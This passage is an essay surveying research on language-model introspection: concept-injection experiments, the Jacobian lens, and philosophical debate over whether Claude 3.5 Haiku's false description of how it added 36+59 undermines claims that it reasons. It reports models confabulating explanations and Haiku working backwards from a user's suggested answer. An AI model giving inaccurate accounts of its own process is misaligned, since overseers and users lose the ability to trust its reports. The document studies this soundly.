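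A further experiment produced clearer confabulation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it gave a reason for having said it, much as people in the choice-blindness studies defended a photograph they had rejected. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. The model's judgment of whether it had meant the word therefore depended on its earlier activations, even though its explanation was made up.

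### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lindsey's score combines two abilities, detecting an injection and naming the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured them separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Neither model reported detecting anything in the 80 control trials.

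The wrong guesses were largely unrelated to the concepts the researchers had injected. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. A model with partial knowledge of the injected concept should have guessed related words.

Correct names also came later in Qwen's replies than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less often, especially if the injection was in a later layer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In their view, a model that then names the right concept does so because the continuing injection pushes it towards that word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who fill in a plausible explanation afterwards.

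Some of the detections probably came from a bias towards answering yes. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection into a different model as one into themselves. Lederman and Mahowald therefore relied on layers where this happened less. At one of those layers, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

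An independent researcher made 400 injections into Llama 3.1 405B and got no correct reports. The researcher used a compressed version of the model, tested only two concepts (love and text in capitals), required the model to name the concept, and injected mainly at layer 84 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30 and also had little success in later layers, with 4.3% detection at layer 70 and 0.7% correct identification at layer 80. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The researcher suspected that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains Claude. That might be true of meeting Lindsey's full standard, but models from other companies can clearly detect injections.

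### Why the default answer is no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the circuit behind detection, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent of the original experiment.

They propose a mechanism with two stages. *Gate* features make the model answer no by default. *Evidence carrier* features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but all of them act on a common set of gates. The model names the concept through a largely separate process in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and identification can occur separately.

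None of these models were trained to detect injections, but ordinary training seems to have given them the ability. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training. The base model and the version trained to imitate example responses both often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. The model combined a false-alarm rate near zero with some correct detections only after it was trained on preferences between responses.

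Training also seems to hide part of the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore still have the information. Direct training can improve detection even more, to 95.5% for the model in *Steering Awareness* (2025).

### Unusual activations and unusual prompts

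A model might detect injections only as something odd, without identifying the oddity as internal. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they changed the prompt without directly altering the activations. These prompts told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts with few false alarms. But they also reported an injected thought in many of the trials with a manipulated prompt. They had no better option, because they could only choose between an injected thought and nothing. Singh and colleagues then added a manipulated prompt as a third choice. Neither model could reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Gemma mostly answered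 that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and co-authors sorted sentences into two groups by a measurement of a model's activations. After seeing labelled examples, the model could label new sentences, an apparent case of self-monitoring. In another observer control, a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of the words did about as well. When Singh and colleagues based the measurement on shuffled labels, so that a sentence's meaning no longer indicated its group, the model did little better than always giving the more common label.

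Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task to address such objections. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which position had changed. The text was the same in every case, and they scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not get clues from its own words. A bias towards yes would not help it choose among ten positions.

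Three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The Llama model wrongly reported a change in more than a third of the trials without one.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. One group influences whether the models report a change, and the other influences which position they name. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention to a different word, the models most often named that word's position instead. The models' reports therefore depended on specific internal signals and conveyed more than the presence of a change.

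Singh and colleagues would still not call this introspection. They reserve the word for a separate process that monitors the model's other computations, whereas Zou and colleagues accept the detection of an internal anomaly as long as the report depends on it in the right way. For explanations of arithmetic, this disagreement matters less than a limit common to all these experiments, which is that a model that detects or even locates a foreign state has not described how it computed anything.

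### The words a model is disposed to say

The states behind an answer such as 95 arise without anyone injecting them. To find out which of these a model could report, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the *Jacobian lens*, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The researchers averaged it over token positions in 1,000 prompts:

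J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the change and t′ the position of its effect. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then convert the result into word scores, as the model does after its last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The matrix W turns final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

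The lens is useful because it averages over many contexts. In a single sentence, an activation might favour a word for reasons specific to that sentence. Averaging leaves the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, so a word can score highly while the model is writing about something else.

At any moment, only about 25 of these word patterns are active beyond what chance would produce. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the activations made up of such patterns. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

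To test whether reports depend on the J-space, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it, and when they swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby". A result like this was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the patterns for their effect on words. They therefore also took ordinary concept vectors, like those in the injection experiments, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6% to 7% of a typical vector. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part, rescaled to the same strength.

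The paper draws on global workspace theory, which comes from research on human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes outside awareness, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Why 9 and 7 appear

This lens detected "nine" and then "seven" when a model was told to work out 3²−2 silently while copying a sentence. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

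The model must store the 9 until it can subtract 2, and the stored 9 might be visible to the lens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Many parts of a model may produce or use the same intermediate result, so it is efficient for them to share one representation of it. One possible use is to output the result as a word, which would tend to align the shared representation with that word.

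The copying experiment shows that the numbers are present, but not that the model uses them. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step provide stronger evidence of use. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, so the swap did not simply insert the new answer.

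While Opus 4.5 worked out a longer calculation, (4+17)×2+7, the top lens result followed a similar sequence, from 21 to 42 to 49 in successive layers. Activation patching confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where it appeared.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped a country, month, animal or number word in prompts that applied different operations to it. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way the lens does not match.

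### Why routine character counts do not

When a model continues a text with fixed-width lines, it has to track how many characters it has used so that it can break the line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks and looked for number words with the lens. They then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

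| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The model used the count in all three tasks, but the number appeared in the J-space only when the model had to state it or reason with it. Results for 11 passages followed the same pattern.

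Information can also be in the J-space without affecting a routine task. While the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" there made the model call the passage French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

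The researchers then removed the strongest J-space patterns. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the strongest version of the removal. Its performance on math word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

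### An independent replication

Nanda and two junior colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda accepts the central claim that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and says the core findings replicated.

The details were more mixed. Swapping words changed Qwen's reports only weakly. Instructions to think about something had a moderate effect on the contents of the lens. The tests on several languages and on spelling mistakes replicated well. In questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities. The clear sequence of 21, 42 and 49 is a finding about Claude until someone repeats the arithmetic test successfully on another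 company's model.

Butlin, Shiller and their co-authors, in the same set of commentaries, accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single workspace, since different representations might become available by unrelated routes. They also expect the J-space to match any real workspace only roughly, because it is limited to words in the model's vocabulary. Even without a single workspace, the availability of these representations is enough to make some of a model's reports credible. If the model says it thought of a spider, researchers can check whether a spider representation was present and whether it affected the answer.

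### Is the method of addition out of reach?

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain, write that human introspection is genuine but largely restricted to slow, serial computations, and that people often make up an interpretation of what their minds did in other computations. They suggest that the J-space has the same limitation, citing the finding by Lindsey and colleagues that a model's account of addition has little to do with how it adds. On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it carried the one because it could not report the procedure it really used.

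This is a conjecture for addition. Dehaene and Naccache say the dissociation "isn't yet sufficiently documented". The example comes from attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the experiments with the lens used newer models. The paper's main experiments on arithmetic trace intermediate results through the layers and do not compare a model's explanation of a sum with how it added the numbers.

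The findings make the conjecture plausible. When the model added 4 and 17, the lens showed 21 but not how the model computed it. Nisbett and Wilson made the same distinction between thoughts, which people can report, and the processes that produce them. A model can also use a quantity, such as a character count, without putting it into a reportable form, and an estimate such as "near 92" may be another example. Nanda adds that a representation may stay outside the shared format if only one other part of the model uses it.

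However, "unavailable" may be too strong a word, because the character count entered the J-space as soon as a task required it. A model's estimate of a sum might do the same if the user asked for it, which Haiku's user did not. This is hard to check with the lens, which finds only single-token concepts and could miss the estimate even if it were in the workspace.

Calling addition "automatic" does not explain the false report either. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a task as automatic if a model can do it without the J-space, so someone first has to show that addition meets this definition. A researcher could test this by suppressing the J-space while a model answers 36+59. If the model still answered 95, the sum would count as automatic. The word problems don't test this, because most need several steps and a two-digit sum may need only one.

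A confirmed lack of access would explain why Haiku did not describe its estimate and its lookup of the last digit, but not why it described carrying. Explaining that would still require something like Lindsey and colleagues' proposal that the model had learned the usual explanation from people's writing.

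## Whether a false report discredits the reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer to 36+59 and then a false account of how it got there. Some people take the false account as proof that the model was not reasoning. Others think it shows only that the model cannot describe what it does. Several arguments use this example, and writing out their premises makes them easier to assess.

### From false steps to no reasoning

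Hossenfelder, a physicist who makes science videos, discussed the sum shortly after Anthropic published its analysis. *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), a blog post, transcribes her remarks. She described the model as "free-associating numbers until the right one just sort of vibes into place". She read out the model's account of carrying, called it "completely disconnected" from what the model was doing, and concluded that the model has no self-awareness.

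These are two separate criticisms. The remark about free association is a judgement on the mechanism that Anthropic found, whereas the conclusion about self-awareness rests on the mismatch. A model could free-associate and say so, or carry correctly and describe something else. Run together, however, the two criticisms suggest a stronger argument, which Hossenfelder does not spell out:

1. The steps that the model stated did not produce its answer.
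2. If a system's stated steps did not produce its answer, the system did not reason its way to that answer.
3. So the model did not reason its way to 95.

Premise 1 is probably true of this sum, but "completely disconnected" overstates it, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation leaves out a cause, the computation behind the explanation may or may not have used that cause. The transcript is the same either way, so we can't tell from the model's words how much its explanation drew on the earlier computation.

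Premise 2 is false. The model had already produced 95 when the user asked how, so nothing it wrote next could change whether it had reasoned. Imagine running the conversation twice and, by chance, getting a different second reply each time. In one run the model writes that it carried, and in the other that it estimated the total and looked up the last digit. The same computation produced 95 both times, but premise 2 rules out reasoning only in the run where the model mentions carrying.

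The premise would also imply that people do not reason. The blog post describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children to crawl for about ten metres and then say what they had done. Four-year-olds generally said that they had moved both arms and then both legs, or the reverse. In fact they had moved one arm, then the opposite leg, then the other arm, then the other leg. Children could not describe this pattern until they were at least seven.

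German second graders who learned to answer 18+5−5 without calculating are a closer comparison than crawling, which is not reasoning. For a few trials, they used the shortcut but said they had worked the answer out. If premise 2 were true, a child would have begun to reason only once they described their method correctly. Someone who accepts that result because the earlier uses were unconscious is objecting to the lack of consciousness, and a false report is at most a sign of that lack.

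The comparison with people defeats premise 2, but it gives no positive reason to think the model reasoned. Belief in human reasoning rests on what people do rather than on the accuracy of their reports. Teachers, for example, watch pupils apply a method to unfamiliar numbers on paper and correct their own mistakes. That evidence would still stand if a pupil's account of one sum turned out to be false. Anyone who claims that the model reasoned needs similar evidence.

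A false explanation could be a product of reasoning. Stoljar and Zhang have argued that language models do not think, because thinkers are rational and language models are not. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that an incorrect inference is still an inference. If Haiku inferred from the sum and its answer that it must have carried a digit, it would still have been reasoning about its own method, though badly.

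### When the explanation was the evidence

A more careful argument treats the explanation as evidence:

1. The explanation was the evaluator's reason for thinking that the model had reasoned.
2. The explanation was false.
3. So the evaluator no longer has that reason.

This argument is sound for anyone who relied on the explanation, but its conclusion is modest. Suppose that an evaluator sees only the exchange. The evaluator puts the chance that the model did column addition at 50%, the chance that it used some other orderly method at 20%, and the chance that it guessed or recalled the answer at 30%. If either kind of method counts as reasoning, the chance that the model reasoned is 70%. Now suppose that an experiment rules out column addition and says nothing about the alternatives. The chance that the model reasoned becomes

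20 / (20 + 30) = 40%.

The figures are invented, but they show how a false explanation can reasonably lower someone's confidence without proving the opposite. The drop depends on how much of that confidence came from believing the model used column addition. Someone who already knew that models tend to describe carrying regardless of how they add would have given the explanation little weight, so their confidence would fall only slightly.

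Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a similar standard for a different task, in which language models explain why people made certain decisions. Wang argues that accurate predictions and plausible rationales deserve credit as such, but that neither shows a model has identified what produced a decision. By this standard, Haiku's account of carrying still deserves credit as a plausible rationale, because carrying is a correct way to add 36 and 59.

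The evaluator can then turn to evidence that never depended on the explanation. One source is the model's accuracy on new problems. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that no finite table could answer every possible question in arithmetic, so a finite system that can do so must contain a general procedure. Choi defines a system's intelligence density as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

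where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its complete description. A table of all 10,000 two-digit sums, with 8 bits for each answer, would score log₂(10,000)/80,000, or about 0.00017, and a larger table would score even less. A program for column addition has a fixed length however long the numbers are, so its score grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system *knows* addition only if it behaves like the program.

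By Choi's definition, an electronic circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length does not know addition, because longer numbers would require more hardware. Many people would find that too strict, but the point about tables holds without the definition. A few right answers prove little, because a table could easily hold every two-digit sum. Accuracy on a random sample of sums of two numbers with up to ten digits would be much better evidence of a general procedure, because there are 10²⁰ such sums, too many for a table to hold.

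The better evidence that Haiku did not look up the sum in a table comes from inside the model. The features that helped to add 36 and 59 also helped to predict the year of a journal volume, and changing them changed that year's last digit. Lindsey and colleagues also found "genuine two-step reasoning", alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, when the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They based this conclusion on the same kind of internal evidence, so a false explanation from the model would not have undermined it.

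*Language and Thought* (2025) uses a more generous standard, based only on success. It credits language models with general reasoning because they regularly make reasonably good inferences across a wide range of subjects. It adds that even a model that repeated passages from its training text would face a difficult inference problem in choosing which passage to repeat. By this standard, Haiku's poor description of its own arithmetic is a failure at one task and does not cancel its successes at others. The standard's weakness is that we learn little from it about how a model succeeds, which is what the dispute over 36+59 is about.

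### Explanation as justification

Another reply denies that the model's explanation was false in any way that matters. According to Choi, people who ask "why did you say that?" do not usually want to know which mechanism produced the words. They want reasons that would make the answer make sense. Applied to the sum, the argument is:

1. The user was asking for a reason to believe the answer.
2. The steps that the model gave are such a reason.
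3. So the model answered the question properly, however it had found 95.

Premise 2 is true, because the carry steps prove the answer:

36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 90 + 5 = 95.

The proof does not depend on how anyone found the answer. A mathematician may guess a theorem from examples and later prove it by another route, and this doesn't weaken the proof. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) distinguishes inference as an argument, meaning a set of propositions with premises and a conclusion, from inference as the psychological transition from one belief to another. Haiku's steps form a good argument even though they misdescribe the transition.

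Premise 1 is harder to defend. The user asked "Briefly, how did you get that?", which differs from Choi's example. "Why did you say that?" can easily be a request for reasons, but "how did you get that?" is more naturally a request for the method. The model's reply also reads as a history. It uses the first person and the past tense ("I added", "carried"), gives the steps in order, and ends with "resulting in 95", none of which a bare proof would have needed.

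The wording of the question does not fully settle whether the model was describing its computation or justifying its answer. Pupils write "I carried the 1" when a teacher asks them to show their working, but the teacher may mainly want to know whether they can justify the answer. Researchers could separate the two requests by asking the model in one conversation to show that 36+59 is 95, and in another to describe what it did before it answered, even if that differed from the school method. If it described carrying in both, it would be harder to claim that it was only offering a proof.

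Choi also argues that people are in the same position as models, because a person who explains a remark gives a story about its content and does not report the activity of neurons. This comparison leaves out the procedure, which is a level between content and neurons. People can often describe a procedure correctly without knowing anything about their neurons, as when they say that they counted up from 7 to 11. Haiku described its procedure incorrectly when it gave an explanation about digits and a carry, which is a different failure from not listing its activations. Choi says that a model's justification is correct if it is consistent with the structure of the subject. That is a good test of a proof, but it cannot show which procedure a model used, since every correct method of addition is consistent with arithmetic.

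The explanation can still be useful as a justification, even though it is false as an account of what happened. A user who needs to know whether 95 is right can check the carry steps without knowing where they came from. But a user who wants to know what mistakes to expect needs the actual method, because different methods fail in different ways.

Some false reports also fail as justifications. When Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer and presented 0.8 as a cosine, its explanation neither described how it had reached that number nor proved that the cosine was 0.8.

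### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

So far, "reasoning" has meant little more than an orderly computation that leads from a question to an answer. Some philosophers require more. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Under his *taking condition*, this is an inference only if the person takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason, so one belief merely triggering another does not count.

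It is hard to find anything in Haiku's attribution graph that corresponds to taking 36 and 59 to support 95. Boghossian's account may not apply to the sum, because it covers conscious, voluntary reasoning and excludes automatic processes. But neither problem depends on the report being false. If Haiku had carried the one and said so, the carry could still have been one state triggering another, which would not meet the taking condition.

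In the rain example, the person has to regard the premises as supporting the conclusion, but does not have to know how their mind got from one to the other. Similarly, someone can regard the fact that the numbers are 36 and 59 as supporting the answer 95 and be wrong about how they added them. A defender of the direct argument therefore cannot rely on the claim that a system must know what its steps were to regard them as supporting its answer.

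The taking condition is disputed. Kietzmann (2018) discusses two objections. The first is that the condition leads to a regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief, that belief seems to become another premise. The thinker needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. The second objection is that the condition makes inference too intellectual, because young children seem to draw conclusions without beliefs about what supports what. Kietzmann rejects several attempts to save the condition and proposes a different account of taking.

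Other philosophers would drop the taking condition. Wright (2012) argues for this by comparing inference with rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that an account of inference does not need it. In later work, Boghossian concedes that quick, effortless inferences such as the one about rain seem to involve no state of taking the premises to support the conclusion, although an adult could form one. If people's quick inferences do not need such a state, its absence cannot disqualify a model's quick sum as an inference.

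Gottlieb and colleagues compare the taking condition with two less demanding accounts of inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a transition between thoughts is an inference if a rule built into the mind produces it by responding to the structure of those thoughts. One such rule leads from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", whatever A and B are about. Buckner counts some judgements of similarity as inferences. In his example, lions learn that giraffes, normally too dangerous to hunt, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed.

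On these accounts, whether Haiku is reasoning when it adds could depend on its method. Column addition applies one rule to whatever digits are in the column, which looks more like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's kind of inference than a feature that responds only to 6 and 9 does. Buckner's account might be more favorable to features that group numbers of similar size. On either account, whether the model reasoned would depend on what it did, and its explanation would matter only as evidence of that.

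Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association. They classify a transition from one thought to another by what can change it. An association weakens when its two parts stop occurring together, or when one of them is newly paired with a reward or a penalty, but not because someone offers a reason against it. They argue that further training on text changes transitions in the first way and training on human ratings in the second. They also deny that chatting with a model changes its transitions rationally, though they find this the hardest case to classify.

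Suppose a user asks a model to add 36 and 59 and says that the numbers are in base twelve. Someone who understands place value would answer 93, because 6 and 9 make one twelve and three. If a model with no practice in base twelve also answered 93, it would seem to have changed its method for a reason. But Gottlieb and colleagues would have to say that the user's words had only activated different associations.

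They count association as a kind of thinking, so the "free-associating" in Hossenfelder's remark would not show that the model wasn't thinking. The term is also an odd description of the last-digit pathway, which links 6 and 9 to 5 every time. They also caution that a capacity can involve inference without the whole system inferring anything. Human vision has to work out the shape of the world from ambiguous signals, but people do not say that they infer what they see. An inference-like step in one of Haiku's pathways would therefore not prove that Haiku inferred the answer.

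### Causal structure and heuristics

Philosophers in a different tradition ask how a system is organised inside. Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another lists the meaning of each name and predicate, and derives the meanings of the hundred sentences from those twenty entries. Both theories assign the same meanings to the sentences, so we cannot tell which theory a speaker knows from the speaker's understanding of them.

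The speaker's internal states can distinguish the two theories. If the speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory, a single state helps to explain their understanding of all ten sentences that contain a particular name. Damage to that state should affect all ten, whereas a speaker who had learned a list could lose one sentence and keep the other nine. The knowledge is called tacit because Evans's speaker does not have to be able to state either theory, so a false report would not be surprising.

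The same test applies to addition. A table of 10,000 sums is like the list of a hundred sentences. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 is more like an entry for a name, because it is used in 200 of those sums: the 100 in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and the 100 with those endings reversed. Suppressing it should disrupt the last digit in all 200 without affecting a sum such as 34+52. Researchers have published the effect for 36+59 and for the journal year, but not for the full set.

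Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to understanding. They say a model has *principled understanding* when it stops relying on memorised cases and uses a compact circuit that produces the right output for a whole class of inputs. Their main example is a small transformer that Nanda and co-authors trained to add modulo 113, so that 55+71=126 becomes 13. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to add by rotating points around circles. Beckmann and Queloz do not require the network to explain its method in words, which it could not do.

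They are more cautious about large language models, which they call a "motley mix of mechanisms". Haiku's addition is one of their examples. They think the mechanisms that find the last digits of the sum resemble the way people carry. This comparison is doubtful, because a mechanism that finds only the final 5 of 6+9 discards the ten that a person would carry.

Beckmann and Queloz worry that good mechanisms work alongside poor ones, which can overrule them. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that processed the form of an argument correctly, but others that responded to its content overruled it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being vegetations and vegetations being institutions than one of the same kind about apples, edible fruits and fruits. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but answer that people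 can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases, and that this ability is a reason to trust human understanding.

This is a more serious challenge to Haiku's reasoning than the false report is. A partial answer for this sum is that a close enough estimate and an exact last digit together make a valid method. But nobody has shown that Haiku can detect when its estimate is too far off, or that it would then switch to another method.

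Whether heuristics amount to reasoning is therefore a separate question from the mismatch. Suppose Haiku had said, "I estimated about 92 and looked up the last digit." There would have been no mismatch, but everyone who thinks heuristics fall short of reasoning would still have the same objection.

### Mitchell, Kambhampati and Bubeck

Researchers disagree in a similar way about *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes three positions.

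Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that writing out the steps improves a model's accuracy, but says the text does not necessarily match what happens inside the model and that much of it is useless. Shi and co-authors likewise found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Mitchell does not conclude that such models are worthless, and compares them to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which works through statistical associations that nobody fully understands. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust a model when they cannot easily check its results.

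Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls the written steps "mumblings". His group replaced the correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. When the group trained a model only on correct steps, the model still sometimes wrote invalid ones on the way to a correct solution. His working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the words help a model much as muttering can help a person remember something, and their meaning may hardly matter.

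Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. In May 2026, one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and he says "the model is reasoning like a human would". He attributes some earlier negative findings by researchers at Apple to a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He also thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify each success by how they achieved it.

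Kambhampati's experiments are strong evidence that written steps need not be a record of reasoning, at least in the models and tasks he tested. They are weaker evidence for approximate retrieval, because a model might be reasoning in its activations even if its written steps are irrelevant. He does not deny what the models achieve, and according to Quanta Magazine, he considers the question unresolved.

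Bubeck's argument has the opposite weakness. A correct solution to an open problem is good evidence of a powerful general ability, because it cannot have come from a stored copy of that solution, but it does not show that the ability works as it does in people. Bubeck points to the model's published chain of thought, but OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help. Outsiders can use the summary to follow the mathematics, but not to compare the original working with the model's internal computation.

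Mitchell's position fits the 36+59 case best, because on her view a result can be right even if the stated reason for it is wrong. However, she and the others are discussing text that comes before an answer, whereas Haiku wrote its explanation afterwards.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. For addition, this would mean testing a model on longer numbers, unfamiliar formats and long chains of carries. The model's usefulness would depend on how well it did on these tests, not on whether its explanations were accurate.

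### What an evaluator may infer

An explanation can be correct because it proves the answer or because it accurately describes how the model found the answer. An evaluator who does not distinguish the two may mistake a good proof for evidence about the model's procedure.

| What the evaluator has | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The model got this sum right. | Whether it calculated, recalled or guessed |
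| Correct answers to many new sums | The model has a general way of adding. | Which procedure it uses, and where that procedure fails |
| An explanation that proves the answer | The answer is right, and the model can write a valid argument for it. | Whether the stated steps produced the answer |
| A correct answer and an explanation that proves it | The model can both solve and justify the sum. | Whether one computation lies behind both |
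| An explanation that interventions confirm | The model used the stated steps on the sums tested. | Whether it knew this from its own states or from general knowledge |

Haiku gave a correct answer and a valid proof, but these cannot establish that the model followed its stated procedure. Repeating the exchange with other sums would not help much, because a model that adds by one method and always describes another could still give a correct answer and a valid proof each time.

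Under Wang's requirements for crediting an explanation, the evaluator should name the claim under test, here that a carried 1 entered the calculation of the tens digit. The evidence should rule out a weaker explanation, such as that the model wrote out the textbook method as an outsider could. The test should suit the claim, which here means intervening on the supposed carry. The conclusion should cover only the model and the kinds of sum tested.

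A false explanation supports equally limited conclusions. It gives the evaluator a reason to stop relying on that model's accounts of how it adds, and perhaps to doubt its accounts of other quick calculations until someone has checked them. It gives no reason to mark the sum wrong, and it doesn't show how the model would do on the next one. The evaluator can find that out more directly by giving the model another sum.
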